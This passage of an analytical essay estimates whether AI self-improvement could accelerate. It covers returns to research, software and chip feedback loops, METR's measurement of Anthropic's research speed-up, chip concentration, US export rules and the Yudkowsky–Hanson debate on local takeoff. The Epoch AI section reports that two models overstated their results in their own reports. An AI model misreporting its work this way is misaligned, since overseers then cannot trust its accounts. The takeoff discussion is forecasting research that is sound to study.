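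The example also shows why chip data can't show whether this will happen. Human researchers have always thought at the same speed, so a law of doubling every 18 calendar months fits the record as well as a law of doubling every 18 months of researchers' thinking. The two laws give different forecasts only once researchers think faster. Yudkowsky concluded that Moore's law can't forecast when AI will arrive.

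In the discussion below the essay, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that a loop in which each kind of growth encourages the next doesn't necessarily accelerate. Yudkowsky agreed that if returns are poor enough, adding the feedback slows growth. Whether growth accelerates therefore depends on the size of the returns.

### Returns to research

The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Suppose AI does the research, and chips that are twice as good run twice as many AI researchers for the same money. Each doubling of the workforce then produces *r* doublings in chips, which double the workforce *r* more times. Growth speeds up if *r* is above 1, because each round produces more doublings than the one before, and fades if *r* is below 1.

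Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but the workforce doing it is twice as large, so it takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long. The first doubling in the table takes two years.

| *r* | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Successive doublings, in years | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | the same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 5 | 1.15 times | 2, 1.15, 0.66, 0.38 | 4.7 years |
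| 2 | 1.4 times | 2, 1.4, 1, 0.7 | 6.8 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 2, 2, 2, 2 | no end |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2, 4, 8, 16 | no end |

The top row shows Yudkowsky's series, in which improvements never get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues' work on research productivity makes it possible to estimate *r* for real chips.

1. Between 1971 and 2014, the effort that went into chip research rose 18-fold. That is 4.2 doublings in 43 years, or ln 18/43 = 6.7% a year.
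2. Chip density doubled about every two years, which is 21.5 doublings, or ln 2/2 = 35% a year.
3. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an *r* of about 5.

The value of *r* depends on how one measures chip progress, but all these values are well above 1. With Burg and Ausubel's slower doubling time for chip density, 33 months, *r* is just under 4. With the price of a transistor, which halved every 17 months for decades, *r* is about 7.

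The table also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. If they duplicate so much of each other's work that doubling their number speeds up progress by only 41%, growth still accelerates, but the series for an *r* of 5 takes just over eight years instead of 4.7.

### Do falling returns rule out an explosion?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad reads the same data as evidence against an explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. Outside chips, he notes that a billion dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised spending on farm research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He argues that AI systems doing research would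 face the same problem, and that even a small fall in productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

Thorstad is right that better researchers don't make the problem easier. But if AI does the research, the workforce can grow as chips improve. Chip density rose about three-million-fold while the difficulty of chip research rose 18-fold, so a workforce that grew in step with density would have far outgrown the difficulty. The actual researchers were people, and better chips didn't add to their number. Falling returns explain why huge increases in effort produced only steady progress in the past, but they don't show that progress would stay steady if better chips meant more researchers.

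Thorstad's conclusion follows only if something else pushes *r* below 1 or stops research effort from growing with the technology. He suggests that bottlenecks could do this, because the parts of a process that AI can't speed up limit the gain for the whole, as in Amdahl's law. Physical limits could also do it, since conventional chips probably have only about a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency left.

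An *r* of 5 may overstate how much AI would accelerate chip progress. Research effort in the chip data includes equipment as well as people, and AI might multiply only the thinking. If thinking accounts for half of research effort and can partly replace equipment, *r* falls to 2.5, which is still above the 1 needed for acceleration. If thinking accounts for less than a fifth, *r* falls below 1. The value of 5 also comes from decades when there was plenty of room to shrink transistors, and it could drop as that room runs out.

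Companies would also have to keep using the gains for more research. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model of world population in which hyperbolic growth reached infinity by 2026. For centuries, a larger population had produced more output, which in turn supported more people. Then people in richer countries began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer led to a larger population. AI companies could similarly break their own loop, for example by selling most of their computing power to customers instead of using it for research.

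Below Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper, commenters argued about how much weight to give falling returns. One pointed out that standard economic models predict hyperbolic growth even when ideas get much harder to find, as long as AI can replace most human work and the proceeds can buy more AI. A defender of the paper replied that it treats falling returns as only one of five reasons for doubt, and that Thorstad is complaining that nobody has made a strong enough positive case to overcome those reasons. That complaint was reasonable in 2022, when no company had measured AI's effect on its own research.

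### Software, chip technology and chip production

AI could improve itself in other ways than through better chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the research group Forethought, describes three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips or, with robots, builds more chip factories. The delays below are those of recent training runs, chip generations and factories.

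| Loop | Delay before a gain feeds back | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Software | up to a few months, for a large training run | about 0.5–1.8 |
| Chip technology | about two years for a generation of chips | about 4–7 |
| Chip production | two to five years for a factory | about 1 |

Software is the quickest partly because a better program can run on every existing chip, while a better chip design helps only the chips that factories make afterwards. In chip production, *r* is close to 1 because twice as many factories make about twice as many chips. Production alone therefore gives steady exponential growth, at a pace that depends on how fast factories and robots can build more factories and robots.

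The value of *r* is hardest to establish for software, because it depends on what counts as effort. Algorithmic efficiency has grown between 2.1- and 3.5-fold a year, or 1.1 to 1.8 doublings. If effort means a research staff that doubles every year, *r* is between 1.1 and 1.8, and the loop accelerates. If it means computing power for experiments that grows fivefold a year, as training compute does, *r* is only 0.5 to 0.8, and the loop slows down unless developers keep adding chips.

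The loops also reinforce one another. If AI does the research, its total workforce depends on software multiplied by chips. If doubling the workforce leads to 0.7 doublings in software and 0.5 in chips, the workforce grows by another 1.2 doublings. Because that is more than one doubling, the two loops together can accelerate even though each would fade by itself. Davidson and colleagues expect the loops that include hardware to start more gradually but think they could still become very fast.

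A delay that AI can't shorten turns runaway growth back into ordinary exponential growth. If making and installing a new generation of chips always takes at least six months, the doubling times in Yudkowsky's series become 2, 1, ½, ½, ½... years, and computing speed never becomes infinite in a finite time. Ten doublings then take seven years instead of just under four. They would take twenty at the old pace, so a date extrapolated from that pace would still be more than a decade too late.

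### Would scarce computing throttle the software loop?

A company that automates its software research could soon have millions of AI researchers but hardly any more chips than before. If every idea needs a test on a large cluster, most of those researchers would have to wait. Whitfill and colleagues built this limit into their forecast by treating computing as the only input to better algorithms. They note that this rules out a singularity from software alone, since a fixed stock of chips would then mean a fixed amount of research. But because they assume that computing is the bottleneck, their forecast can't count as evidence for it.

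A more general formula treats research output as

(½*L*^ρ + ½*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *L* is labour, *E* is computing for experiments and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. Both start at 1. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes √(*LE*), so a million times as much labour produces a thousand times as much research. With ρ at −0.2, no amount of labour can raise output more than 32-fold, and with ρ at −1 it can't even double it completely.

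The values of ρ that lead to these very different futures give similar results in ordinary conditions. Ten times as much labour raises output 3.2-fold when ρ is 0 and 2.8-fold when it is −0.2, a difference that would be hard to detect in a real laboratory. No laboratory has yet had a million times more researchers per chip than its rivals, so the value of ρ at that ratio is mostly guesswork.

Davidson argues in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that abundant AI labour would find ways round the shortage of compute. It could plan experiments more carefully, run them at a smaller scale and write more efficient code for them. A commenter on Harris's summary made a similar point about inputs in general, saying that researchers who lack data can develop methods that need less of it.

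The weakest part of this argument is its reliance on smaller experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues tested a decade of improvements, most of the total gain came from methods whose benefit appears only in large training runs. Millions of AI researchers might predict better than people which ideas will work at scale, but they would still need some large runs to check their predictions.

### METR's study of Anthropic

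The most detailed evidence about the software loop comes from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from the evaluator METR worked there from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the data included employee surveys and results from unreleased models.

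METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of abilities to compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

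METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, so a hardware forecast based on training compute would have missed it. Algorithmic progress must also have sped up by a larger factor than overall progress did. If scores rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute, and training compute kept growing fivefold a year, then doubling the overall pace requires algorithmic efficiency to improve three to four times as fast as before. If the overall pace rose to only 1.4 times its earlier rate, which is METR's lower figure, algorithmic efficiency would need to improve about twice as fast.

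METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace, instead of 2 times, without the extra help from AI. METR called this judgement very uncertain and thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025.

A change of this size can have other causes. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers started training models to reason at length. It also warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's results have the same weakness, since they cover well-specified tasks and many of the benchmarks are nearly saturated.

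Outsiders can't properly check the conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to its summary, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR took no payment. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work.

Anthropic's own figures were similar. Its public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speed-up, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models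 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found nothing, including shortages of computing power or data, that was obviously about to stop the acceleration. That is some evidence against a computing bottleneck, but Anthropic's spending on computing was growing about fourfold a year at the time, so the finding doesn't show how fast the software loop would run on a fixed stock of chips. AI also had not yet made "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, so people were still essential to the loop.

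### From more code to more progress

The amount of code a company writes is a poor measure of its research. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to conclude that if a line of code is still worth as much as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagreed.

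The disagreement is partly about whether coding limited research. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the day coding and half on other work, and useful research needs both in fixed proportion. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend the whole day on the other work and get at most twice as much done. Much of an eightfold rise in code would then add little. Kwa can answer that such a large rise suggests the proportions aren't fixed. But one commenter on Kwa's post described a team that now tests more product ideas and finds good ones about as often as before.

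*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from early 2026, estimated that AI made engineering at leading companies 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. These figures are consistent if engineering limits the speed of about a third of the work. By autumn, METR's estimate for Anthropic was much higher. The difference probably comes partly from rapid growth in AI's contribution over the year and partly from the two methods measuring different things.

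Controlled trials would be better evidence than estimates, but they have become harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models speed up software developers, unlike models from early 2025, but that its method of measuring the effect had become unreliable.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (*Research acceleration*, 2026). It cautioned that research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably rise less than the activity it had measured.

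OpenAI's researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August as their use of coding agents grew, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. But their computing resources had also grown substantially, so how much of the increase came from the agents is unclear. Of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half still required someone to step in at least once.

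A November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), looked at shorter tasks that researchers had given to agents. In October the agents completed 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours without any help, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Some researchers used $23,000 worth of agents a day.

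A doubling in seven months is fast, but the success rate doesn't directly measure research speed. A failed attempt may still save time, or a researcher may spend an hour discovering that it failed. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, presumably those they expect agents to manage.

### No speed-up at Google DeepMind, and a test of invention

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant acceleration in its own work, even though AI wrote most of its production code. An internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing and organisational investment.

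The difference between the companies may be real. *My picture of the present in AI* guessed months earlier that Google DeepMind was getting much less of a speed-up than its rivals, because its models were worse at coding and its staff probably used them less effectively. The company's message changed within weeks. In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, but it could reflect newer information.

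The companies' studies mostly measure how well AI helps with research that people have planned. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could come up with an important idea themselves. It asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but didn't fully solve the task.

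This was a single hard problem, and most human researchers would probably also fail to invent a leading training method on demand. But *r* describes what happens when AI supplies all of the research effort. An AI that monitors training runs well but rarely has good ideas speeds up only part of the work, and people still do the rest at their own pace. None of the companies' studies measured chip research, so the loop with the highest *r* has the least direct evidence.

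### Speeding up research once or continuously

Yudkowsky compared a one-off improvement to buying a single bond, which pays a little extra every year. Wealth grows exponentially only if the owner keeps reinvesting the income. Similarly, how far AI's help with research would move a forecast date depends on whether it produces a one-off improvement or gains that are reinvested in further improvements.

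In Jones's model of research, if AI permanently doubled research effort and then helped no further, progress would speed up for a while, then return to its old pace with the technology *r* doublings ahead of its old path. Software with an *r* of 1 would gain one doubling in efficiency. Effective computing for leading models has been growing at least tenfold a year, so they would reach any given level only about three months sooner. Chips with an *r* of 5 would end up five doublings ahead, which is ten years of progress at the traditional pace, but the first half of that gain would take about eight years to arrive.

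If AI's contribution to software research instead doubles every year, efficiency doubles one extra time each year. A level of effective computing that was five years away then arrives in about four. It arrives much sooner still if AI's contribution grows with its own ability, as in the table for *r*, because each gain shortens the wait for the next. METR's comparison has only one year of data after the change, which is too little to tell these cases apart. If the pace at Anthropic doubles again by late 2027 without faster growth in computing, a one-off gain will be much less plausible.

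## Who has the hardware and how evenly change would spread

In autumn 2026, AI seemed to be speeding up research at Anthropic, while Google DeepMind had measured no speed-up. Projecting the world's total computing power gives a single date for the singularity and leaves out such differences between developers. Developers buy chips from the same few manufacturers, so they benefit from much the same hardware trend, but they differ in how many chips they can afford or are allowed to buy. This affects where advanced AI appears first and how long everyone else waits for it.

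### Kurzweil's answer to unequal access

Kurzweil expects new technology to spread quickly from the rich to everyone else. In *The Singularity Is Near* he argues that only the rich can afford a technology when it doesn't yet work well. It then becomes merely expensive and works better, and eventually it works very well and costs almost nothing. Mobile phones are his usual example. In 2005 he estimated that this progression took about ten years, and he expected it to take about five years by 2015 and two or three by 2025.

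Dave Karpf, who studies the history of predictions about digital technology, objects to a conclusion people often draw from such expectations, that nobody needs to worry about inequality because progress will make everyone better off. *Silicon Valley is the Church of Moore's Law* (Karpf, 2023) describes this belief as widespread in the technology industry. His criticism is of the industry in general rather than Kurzweil.

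Some of Karpf's own evidence supports Kurzweil. In *Wired* product reviews from the 1990s, he found $6,000 laptops and $8,000 flat-screen televisions, and people who waited a couple of years could buy something better for half the price. By 2023, such rapid improvement had largely stopped. That year's iPhone cost about the same as the previous one, and Karpf describes the main change as a different charging socket.

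Karpf also writes that only wealth inequality has grown exponentially. A reader replied that the richest 1% of American households held 28.3% of the country's net worth in 1998 and 32% in 2022, a modest rise. Another pointed out that $10–15 million is enough to belong to that 1%, so the figure is a poor measure of billionaires' wealth. "Exponentially" is probably too strong, but Karpf's main objection doesn't depend on it. His objection is that cheap products let people use a technology without giving them a share in the companies that make it or any influence over how it develops.

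### How quickly AI becomes cheap

For the use of AI, the evidence favours Kurzweil. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given quality of AI output falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 with today's best model would cost $1 in three to just over four years. The same fall would take two years at the rate they found for the highest scores on science questions, and 13 years at the rate for the lowest. Kurzweil's two or three years is therefore about right for the abilities that are improving fastest.

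Some of these abilities soon run on hardware people can buy for their homes. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OLMo 3.1 Think, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, achieves results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, OLMo 3.1 Think takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming card such as the RTX 4090, while Grok 4 would take up about 1,400 gigabytes, the memory of 18 H100s. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and OLMo 3.1 Think five months later.

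That comparison covers just a few benchmarks, and small models often do worse on work that the benchmarks don't include. In August 2025, Epoch AI made a broader comparison and found that the best models that could run on a single gaming graphics card were six to twelve months behind the best models overall.

The newest abilities can stay expensive even while older ones become cheap. Gundlach and colleagues found that running some models on a software engineering benchmark cost thousands of dollars, and they warn that this is hard on small academic groups, especially when a study compares many models. A lag of a few months matters little to someone who wants help with a letter, but it may do serious harm to a company defending its network against attackers who have newer AI.

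### Who owns and who uses the chips

Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone owned roughly a quarter, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

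These companies rent out much of their computing power, so the company that owns a chip is often not the one using it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the largest developers used in December 2025 for research, training and running their models.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
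| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million |

The total is about 6 million, or roughly a third of the world's AI computing power. Far more people use the results. OpenAI alone has around a billion users, and in 2025 it used about half of its computing power to serve them. So AI spread to a large part of humanity within a few years, much as Kurzweil expected, while the hardware needed to develop it became more concentrated.

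AI computing power is even more concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Estimates for China vary with what they include. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rented abroad. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by then (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total. China had 15% of the performance of the computing clusters in Epoch AI's data for May 2025. Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in supercomputing, had very little.

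China is unlikely to close the gap soon with chips of its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. In 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have about 11 times as much usable fast memory as Huawei and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for about 100 times the total. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output.

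The United States depends on other countries too. Stanford HAI notes that TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip. A war or blockade there could delay AI in every country.

### Do specialised chips end the sharing of progress?

For decades a faster processor helped almost everyone who used a computer. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, argued that this was ending. Buyers in many industries had funded each new generation of general-purpose chips, and the improvements attracted more buyers. But by 2013 computing per dollar on these chips was growing by only 8% a year, compared with 48% in 2000–2004. Specialised chips became more attractive, and each user who switched left less money to improve the general-purpose ones.

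Electric motors had developed the same way. In the 1910s the Hamilton Beach company sold a universal home motor that people could attach to a sewing machine or other appliances. Universal motors never improved fast enough to suit every use, so manufacturers now build a different motor into each appliance. A blender's motor is 350 times as powerful as a small hand-held fan's.

Thompson and Spanuth worked out when it pays to switch. A specialised chip is faster but costs more, because few buyers share the cost of designing it. For the same money, a user could buy a series of ordinary chips over *T* years, each better than the last. The specialised chip is the better choice if its speed, compared with that of today's ordinary chip, is at least

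(e^(*rT*) − 1)/(*rT*)

where *r* is the growth rate of ordinary chips. This expression is the average speed of the ordinary chips over the *T* years. With a design cost of $30 million, a production cost of $50 per chip and a new ordinary chip every four years, *T* = 2 × (1 + 600,000/*N*), where *N* is the number of specialised chips made. For *N* = 167,000, *T* is 9.2 years. If ordinary chips improve by 48% a year, their average speed over that time is about ten times today's, so the specialised chip has to be ten times as fast to be worth buying.

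| Speed-up from specialising | Chips needed when ordinary ones improve 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

When ordinary chips improve more slowly, many more uses justify their own specialised chips. Thompson and Spanuth expected these uses to move into a "fast lane" and the rest to stay in a "slow lane". The slow lane would include work that doesn't suit specialised chips, such as bank databases. A bank can't process two $100 withdrawals from a $125 account in parallel, because it might approve both. The slow lane would also include fields with too few users, such as climate modelling, and groups of small users who can't organise a joint order. In the long run everyone might suffer, because people who have rewritten their software for specialised chips are slow to move to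 whatever replaces silicon, so companies have less reason to develop it.

The first part of this has largely held for AI chips. From 2015 to 2022, computing per dollar doubled much faster on GPUs than on CPUs. Specialisation also helped Google, the largest owner of AI computing. TPUs make up nearly 4 million of its 5 million H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI attributes its lead to them.

The rest of the argument has held up less well. Many of the experts Thompson and Spanuth interviewed doubted that shrinking transistors beyond the 7-nanometre generation would be profitable. TSMC reached 5 nanometres about two years later, and demand for AI has since given chipmakers a strong reason to build more leading-edge factories. Makers of ordinary processors can use those factories too, so demand for AI chips has helped to pay for progress in ordinary processors.

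AI chips also turned out to be less specialised than they looked in 2018. A single neural network can now translate, write software and prove theorems, so one kind of chip serves users with very different needs. Small users can rent these chips by the hour, which Thompson and Spanuth expected to help them. They also predicted that people would adapt their methods to suit the chips, and weather forecasters have begun to do this by running neural networks alongside their physical models. I think specialisation has therefore divided users less than Thompson and Spanuth feared. But people forecasting a singularity still shouldn't apply the AI chip trend to work that runs on ordinary processors.

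### The American rule on renting chips abroad

Governments can also decide who benefits from better hardware. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries and use them remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency in charge of export controls, says a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to stop this (BIS 2026).

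According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the width of the numbers in bits. An H100 counts for about 15,840 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts it at about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s.

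Linked data centres count as one, so a company can't avoid the limit by spreading its work across several sites. Data centres that already provide more than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also introduces licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts American companies. Smuggling may be one reason for including Malaysia. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

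The limit is far too low for training a leading model. Even at peak speed, 750 H100s would take more than twenty years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

Chinese developers expect delays. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects a release to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Cornelißen writes that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, would in that case not appear until mid-2027. Another developer, Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 and then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

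Chips are only part of the reason. Z.AI was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported that growing use of distillation could make the chip restrictions less effective. Distillation reduces the computing a developer needs to catch up with a rival, so the chip shortage is a bigger obstacle now that distillation is harder.

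Progress doesn't necessarily slow in proportion to the gap between releases. If Moonshot took twice as long but made each model twice as large an improvement, its users would only get the gains later and in bigger steps. But a shortage of chips also limits how many people a company can serve. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions to Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

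### Same chips, different dates

Suppose a large developer has just trained a model with a new ability, and a small developer has a tenth as much computing power. Both buy the same chips at the same prices, and computing power per dollar grows 49% a year. If the small developer's budget and methods don't change, it must wait ln 10/ln 1.49 = 5.8 years to train the same model. The wait is shorter if it can also raise its budget or copy better methods. In the table, a developer with a growing budget has 3.3 times as much computing power each year, matching the growth in the world's AI computing power since 2022. Copied methods cut the computing power needed to a third each year.

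| Small developer's situation | Effective computing grows | Years behind |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, old methods | 1.5 times a year | 5.8 |
| Growing budget, old methods | 3.3 times a year | 1.9 |
| Fixed budget, copied methods | 4.5 times a year | 1.5 |
| Growing budget, copied methods | 9.9 times a year | 1.0 |

The chip trend is the same in every row, but the delay ranges from one year to almost six. Better methods matter so much here that the small developer does better with a fixed budget and good access to other people's ideas than with a growing budget and no new ideas.

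Real delays have been shorter still. Gundlach and colleagues report that open-weight models trail the best models by only a few months. Distillation is one likely reason. Another is that a developer with fewer chips can devote a larger share of them to one big training run.

### Would a takeoff be local or widespread?

If AI begins to improve itself, a lead of a few months might grow instead of disappearing. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, in an exchange that included Yudkowsky's thought experiment about chip engineers who run on their own chips. Both accepted that AI could bring extremely fast growth, but they disagreed about whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world.

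Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could get far ahead of all the others. He expected general intelligence to depend on a few deep insights, which one team might find first. That team's AI might then rewrite its own software and go from below human level to far above it in weeks or even hours, too quickly for rivals to copy. He pointed out that human brains aren't very different from chimpanzee brains, yet chimpanzees have no share in human civilisation. He also doubted that AIs with different designs could easily exchange what they had learnt.

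Hanson based his case on economic history. Farming economies doubled in size about every 900 years and industrial ones about every 15. The next change might shorten the doubling time to weeks or months, but he expected it to spread widely, as the earlier changes had. Britain industrialised first and gained a large advantage, but other countries copied its methods and caught up. Hanson thought that most progress consists of many small improvements made by different people, who trade them or can't keep them secret. A project working alone would have to do without everyone else's improvements.

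Yudkowsky allowed that a fairly small team with modest resources might start a takeoff, but in 2026 every leading developer uses more than half a million H100 equivalents. That makes an unknown project less likely to take the world by surprise, although a big enough software discovery could still change this. Very few organisations can compete at this scale, so even a "widespread" takeoff might at first involve only a handful of companies.

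Among those companies, the leader's advantage in hardware is small. OpenAI used about 10% more computing power than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, and the estimates are too uncertain to tell which was ahead. OpenAI's computing power was growing fourfold a year, so a 10% lead equals less than four weeks of growth. At the same rate, even SpaceXAI was only about nine months behind.

The leaders also depend on other companies for more hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and SpaceX, which has its own AI developer, rents chips to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. Hanson expected this kind of trade. A project could outgrow the rest of the world only if it kept its suppliers' cooperation or got nearly all its gains from software.

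Other hardware trends have little bearing on how evenly change would spread. Cheaper chips help every buyer, so they raise total computing without changing who is ahead. National totals don't show whether one project dominates, because a country with 72% of the computing could have one dominant project or five equal ones.

The hardware figures also don't measure how fast one project's software might improve. A developer with a tenth of the world's AI chips and software 100 times as efficient as anyone else's would have about 11 times as much effective computing power as everyone else combined.

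How long a leader could keep its advantage depends on how quickly it finds new methods and how quickly rivals copy them. If rivals copy each improvement after six months and effective computing grows tenfold a year, the leader stays about three times ahead. If effective computing grows tenfold a month, the same delay puts the leader a million times ahead.

Distillation supports Hanson's view that knowledge spreads easily, because one model can learn from another's answers even if their designs differ. But Z.AI's delay suggests that developers can make this harder, and Anthropic withheld most of METR's strongest evidence about Anthropic's faster research to avoid helping competitors. So far the leading developers have stayed within months of one another, which fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because the runaway growth he described starts only once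 AI can do research without people.
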